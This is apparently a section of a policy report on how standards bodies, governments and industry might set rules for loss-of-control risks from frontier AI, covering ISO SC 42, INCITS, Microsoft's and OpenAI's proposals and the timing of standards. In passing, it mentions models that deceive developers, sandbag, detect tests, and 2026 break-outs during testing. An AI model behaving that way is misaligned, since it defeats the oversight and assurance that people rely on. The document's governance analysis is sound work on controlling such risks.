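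The internet is a poor model for AI standards because internet firms had to agree on protocols for their networks to connect, while AI developers have much less reason to agree on demanding safety rules. ISO once tried to write internet standards, but newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force won more support. If AI companies bypassed ISO in the same way, a new industry body could work quickly and still settle for weak rules. Formal bodies can supply some outside pressure, because governments refer to their standards and auditors certify companies against them.

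The argument also holds that a standard alone can't give evaluators of advanced AI enough detail. A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and required performance, but methods for testing AI change faster than committees work, and some properties of a model appear only after people start using it. Someone therefore has to write precise technical specifications to go with the standard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, already publishes benchmarks that could fill in the testing step of a more general procedure.

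Roberts and Ziosi oppose speeding up ISO's procedures so that it can write these specifications itself, because this could weaken the consensus that gives ISO's documents their standing and would still leave ISO slower than consortia and government institutes. They prefer a division of labour in which formal bodies write management rules for established, "trailing-edge" problems and partners write the technical detail for "leading-edge" ones. ISO has been moving in this direction since the 1990s. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI have formal links with SC 42, but the government AI safety institutes' links with it appeared weak in 2025.

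Their case study was fairness, not loss of control, and they do not present it as representative. Fairness is difficult to standardise partly because countries disagree about values. American employers often use a four-fifths rule, which treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Countries are less likely to disagree about whether a model should deceive its developer, though they may well disagree about how much risk to accept. The argument about speed probably applies to loss of control at least as well as to fairness.

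*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares the options by how quickly a group could respond, how legitimate its standards would be and how much expertise it would have. SC 42's broad membership rates high on legitimacy but low on the other two. A small group of like-minded governments has the opposite strengths, and the paper suggests it for safety thresholds. A group that included both the United States and China falls in between and might suit plans for responding to incidents. These ratings are judgements, and they were made before people such as James Gealy took on influential drafting roles. They still show that a faster group would have less legitimacy, since a threshold agreed by eleven allies would have little authority in China.

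### Formal projects already under way

One American and one international project show what starting now could look like. In June 2026, INCITS, whose AI committee prepares the US position in SC 42, invited people to join the American project, 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a consensus-based framework that covers every stage of risk management and is written specifically for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, publicly supports it.

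It is unclear whether the project will cover loss of control. ANSI gives cybersecurity and biological threats as examples and does not mention loss of control, deception or evaluation gaming. But the list is open-ended, and Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee, referred to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". ANSI also planned a conference session on the project for July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley researchers had already written a risk-management guide that covers deception and sandbagging, which the drafters could draw on.

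ANSI announced no timetable, and INCITS does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. The scope INCITS chooses will matter under California's Senate Bill 53, because large developers must describe how they use such standards. If the INCITS framework left out scheming, a developer could still cite it as a standard written specifically for frontier AI, and a reader might reasonably assume that experts had considered the risk and dismissed it.

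The international project is at an even earlier stage. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the announcement of a podcast interview in May, lists Gealy as editor of a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the "Safety of AI models, systems and applications". A preliminary work item lets a committee study a subject before deciding whether to propose a standard. The work item's title is broad enough to include loss of control, but the interview topics Z/Yen lists are cyber threats, real-world harms and benchmarks that have become too easy for current models.

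No proposal from this work appears to have gone to a ballot since May. If SC 42 began the study this spring and took the full two years its rules allow, then the full 36 months for drafting, the final vote would come in about 2031. The committee could move faster, especially if Gealy's group produced a nearly finished text during the study.

One argument for starting early is that the process is slow, and another is that committees find it hard to widen a project's scope later. A project that began with a broad scope and modest requirements could add tests for deception once researchers had better ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends that governments adopt the safeguards people already agree on, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve.

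### The case for government requirements

Neither of these approaches settles who should decide how much risk the public has to bear. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that this decision must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Others include the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop a model's release.

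Britain tests models through the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that this cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. That September, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but the episode supports the committee's concern. A formal standard would not have helped, because it cannot overrule a foreign government or oblige a company to hand over a model.

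Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for legal requirements. Under its proposal, governments would have to test the most advanced models before release, in addition to testing by the developer and independent assessors. Governments would also set standards for safety and robustness, and place graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research on their own. The company refers to "loss-of-control incidents" in the previous six months, using the term more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report* does.

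This position is notable because Microsoft staff have led several national delegations to JTC 21. The company still advises governments to build on practices already emerging in industry and to involve industry experts from the start, while keeping authority over the requirements. Companies could therefore supply much of the text, as they do in standards committees, but a minister or regulator could reject it.

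*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal in the United States, is more specific about timing. NIST would work with national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and the agencies would publish the levels within six months. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They would be based on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

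Six months is a small fraction of the time SC 42 would need. But nuclear engineers and microbiologists can base their categories on long experience of how materials and germs behave. Officials would have no comparable basis for grading a model that might hide its abilities, and a deadline would not give them one. They could base safeguards on things they can check, such as how much a model can do without human approval, but a category based on its tendency to deceive would be much harder to apply.

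Governments can also be slow to agree. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a British government struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The MPs themselves point out that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

Supporters of voluntary standards had already made their case when the MPs and Microsoft published theirs. In October, the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation, while acknowledging that it left other questions about governing frontier AI open. The strongest practical argument for this path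 is that companies can start at once. Its weakness, which the MPs identified in Britain, is that a company can usually ignore an outside assessment it disagrees with.

Some developers want both legislation and standards. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. OpenAI also takes part in SC 42 and in several voluntary bodies.

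### Routes from informal practice to formal standard

Formal committees rarely need to start from nothing, because other organisations are already documenting how to test and control advanced models. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 12 October 2026, sets out a plan to develop best practice with companies and other partners. The results could later inform formal standards, but the institute does not seek to make them compulsory. It is particularly concerned about risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. The break-outs disclosed in July happened during development or other testing, which product standards seldom cover.

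Informal work can take time too. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the international network of government institutes began in 2024 and completed its first guide in July 2026. At a meeting that month, members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate AI agents.

NIST's "zero drafts" are a more direct route into the formal system, since NIST writes them for standards bodies to develop. Roberts and Ziosi think these drafts can save time and involve more people, and suggest using them more in formal standards work. Some civil society representatives they interviewed were sceptical, because commenting on a draft gives people less influence than a place on the committee that finishes it.

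ISO and IEC have also long let outside organisations submit finished specifications for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that specifications taking such shortcuts receive less rigorous scrutiny, and the same concern applies to the adoption process introduced in October 2026. For loss of control, the shortcut would save time only if someone had already written a good specification.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, plans to turn existing international standards and other established frameworks into criteria that an independent assessor can check. This could make ISO/IEC 42001 much more useful, for example by specifying what evidence an auditor should see when a company claims to monitor its agents. But if the standards and frameworks Appia uses all omit scheming, its criteria probably will too. OpenAI gives no date for the first specifications.

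OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, proposes a mechanism to link national and international standards for frontier AI, with common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the proposal also covers AI that improves itself and came days before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to brief the UN Security Council. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July Altman called for an international forum of government representatives and independent technical experts, which he said could act as a "governance mechanism over the labs".

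A forum like this might agree on rules faster than SC 42, where every country has one vote, but it is less certain that countries outside the forum would accept them. China in particular has little reason to adopt standards from a body led by its main competitor unless it has a real part in writing them.

| Route | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS project 594202x | US committee, by consensus | No timetable announced |
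| SC 42's preliminary work item | National bodies | Up to two years of study, then up to 36 months to the final approval stage |
| AI Security Institute's best practice | The institute and its partners; companies choose whether to follow it | Work announced in October 2026; no ballot needed |
| NIST's zero drafts | NIST writes the first text; a standards body decides what to do with it | Saves drafting time, but the usual approval follows |
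| ISO and IEC's adoption process | An outside organisation writes the text; national bodies vote | Skips most of the drafting, but not the vote |
| Appia Foundation | The foundation writes the criteria | No timetable announced |
| OpenAI's proposed mechanism | Governments, with the United States leading | Not yet set up |
| Proposed US hazard levels | Federal agencies | Six months |

### The cost of writing a standard too early

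The most serious danger of an early standard is false assurance. If a model detected that it was being tested, a certificate based on those tests could persuade customers to trust a system they would otherwise have watched more closely. Experts also told Roberts and Ziosi that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after an auditor issued it, because developers keep changing their models. Some thought it might be better to certify the organisation. That would avoid constant retesting, but it would provide little evidence about whether a particular model is deceptive.

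A standard can also protect a developer from criticism or legal liability. In Europe, a harmonised standard does this through the presumption of conformity. Elsewhere, a company could use its certificate in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues, by contrast, that a lack of agreed standards makes it harder for courts to decide who is liable. Both can be true, because an injured person could use a demanding standard to show that a developer had been careless, while a developer could use a weak one to show that it had not.

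Standards can also fix methods in place before they are good. SC 42 usually revises its standards every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. The committee may begin a revision sooner, but it then has to draft and approve the new text. A test published in 2031 could easily remain in the standard until 2036 or later. Companies would have reason to keep paying for it even if newer models could recognise it.

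Some of the methods, such as safety cases, are still unsettled. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal and expects its guidelines to change. It acknowledges that it is hard to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because models acquire new and complex behaviour as they become more capable. If a committee fixed the required contents of a safety case now, it might have to replace them before companies had finished applying them.

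OpenAI still argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An immature method is therefore a much stronger reason to be careful about what a standard prescribes than to have no requirement at all.

### The cost of waiting

While committees wait for better science, laws and contracts continue to refer to existing standards. The longer those standards omit scheming, the more likely it is that a few companies' practices will become the accepted way to manage the risk, without any say from workers, customers or other governments.

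Waiting would delay the tests and also any duties that need no new research, such as naming a person who can shut down an agent. If SC 42 put off its safety project for two years to let research mature, a standard due in 2031 would arrive in 2033.

Microsoft proposes several controls of this kind. Each AI agent would have its own identity, a person or organisation accountable for it, a defined purpose, and only the permissions it needs for its task. Systems outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify. The most consequential systems would also have a "safety brake" that lets someone outside the system pause, isolate or shut it down, and operators would have to test the brake. These controls don't depend on the model being truthful about its intentions. They may not hold against a model that is very good at finding security flaws, as the 2026 break-outs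 suggest, but an auditor could still check that they exist and work in a drill.

The problems with acting early therefore come mainly from prescribing tests and pass marks, while the problems with waiting come largely from leaving out basic duties. A committee could reduce both by putting the duties in a standard and the tests in a separate specification that experts can replace more often. In a related recommendation, OpenAI says American policymakers should create institutions that can take in new evidence and update standards over time. But whoever controls the separate specification gains much of the power. If an industry group controlled it, companies could make the standard easier to meet without reopening it.

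### Where the positions really differ

Roberts and Ziosi are closer to the people who want to start now than the terms "leading-edge" and "trailing-edge" suggest. Limiting permissions, keeping reliable records and rehearsing a shutdown are established computer security practices, so a formal committee could include them in a standard on AI agents without taking on a leading-edge problem. But few people on either side claim that a committee could settle today how to detect a model that hides its aims. Much of the disagreement is about which loss-of-control requirements are ready to standardize, and experts could narrow it by going through the possible requirements one by one.

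They would have more trouble agreeing on who may decide that a risk is acceptable. The MPs regard this as a political decision. Roberts and Ziosi's interviews give that view some support, because standards committees expect members to state objections in technical terms, which makes it hard to argue openly about values. The Frontier Model Forum and others who support a consensus standard may agree in principle, but a framework for managing risk has to address when a risk is too high. Leaving that choice to each developer, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, in effect settles the question in the developers' favour.

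Better tests would not resolve that disagreement. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before building models beyond agreed limits. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass. Researchers may eventually be able to measure how often monitoring fails, but somebody would still have to decide how many failures the public should tolerate.

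People also disagree about whether a weak standard helps or hinders a stronger one. Those who want to start now expect later editions to improve on the first, while sceptics fear that companies will use the first edition to argue that nothing more is necessary. Europe's dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 partly supports both views. The dispute delayed work on quality management, but the weaker text did not prevent a stronger one, largely because a public authority could compare the weaker text with a legal requirement. The Commission has given JTC 21 no such requirement on loss of control.
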